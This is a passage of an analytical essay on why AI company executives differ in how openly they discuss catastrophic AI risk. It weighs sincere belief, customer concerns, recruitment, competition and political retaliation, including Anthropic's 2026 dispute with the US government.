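The simplest alternative explanation is that the quiet executives are saying what they believe. Zuckerberg criticised doomsday talk in 2017, long before chatbots made it a subject for investors, and he was still arguing against a broad slowdown nine years later. Huang has been equally consistent. Both men raise the topic themselves in order to disagree, which they would have no need to do if they privately feared extinction and had learned to avoid the subject. Their companies profit from their view, and that may have helped them reach it, but they can still hold it sincerely.

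This explanation works less well for Pichai, who called the risk "pretty high" when an interviewer pressed him and otherwise says little about it. He seems to have a view that he doesn't volunteer, plausibly because of customers. Alphabet and Microsoft sell AI to hospitals, banks and schools, whose managers would have to explain to their boards why they had bought something its maker considers a threat to humanity. *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (Revell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Nadella said AI companies need to earn "social permission" from the public and that people would not tolerate a narrative of eliminating jobs. An executive who thinks this way about unemployment would be at least as careful when talking about extinction.

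Recruitment better explains why AI executives speak openly about catastrophic risk than why they stay quiet. State of AI reports that Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, and many researchers who fear AI would rather work for someone who shares that fear. Anthropic lost only 1% of the staff it wanted to keep in the twelve months to September 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported by Freedom Bunker. Amodei would risk losing some of that loyalty if he started to play down the danger. Huang has no such group of employees to satisfy at Nvidia, where engineers joined to design chips.

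A chief executive who calls her product dangerous gives rivals a selling point, but she may also attract buyers if the critics of "doom marketing" are right. Coxon thought competition affected conduct more than speech. In his account, people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but feel locked in a race because they believe nobody else would act responsibly. An executive who believes this can speak frankly about the danger and keep building.

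The best-documented penalties come from political retaliation. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use in mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan, the company warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The prospectus also lists political backlash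 against the company's position on safety as a separate risk.

No known securities plaintiff has made a company pay for warning too much, whereas Anthropic has lost government business over its public positions. A general counsel at another AI company would find Anthropic's loss a far more persuasive reason for executives to stay quiet. But that dispute was over what the military could do with Claude, not over anyone's estimate of extinction risk, so it is better evidence of what the government will do to a company that defies it than of what happens when an executive gives a pessimistic interview.

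Optimism also has visible rewards. Trump, who has rejected the doomsday warnings because "whoever wins AI wins", phoned Huang during a conference discussion of AI safety and regulation in August and told the audience, "I'm with you all the way", according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia live updates* (2026). Huang was lobbying him at the time to allow chip exports to China. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation in November, for reasons unrelated to his views on AI risk.

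Fear of the White House can't fully explain executives' silence either. Nadella's company has large government contracts, yet he backed deliberate pacing while the president was dismissing calls for restraint. Amodei has suffered more politically than any other AI executive and remains the most outspoken of those who run a laboratory. Retaliation probably matters most to executives who doubt the danger or are unsure about it, since they would be risking a quarrel with the government over it.
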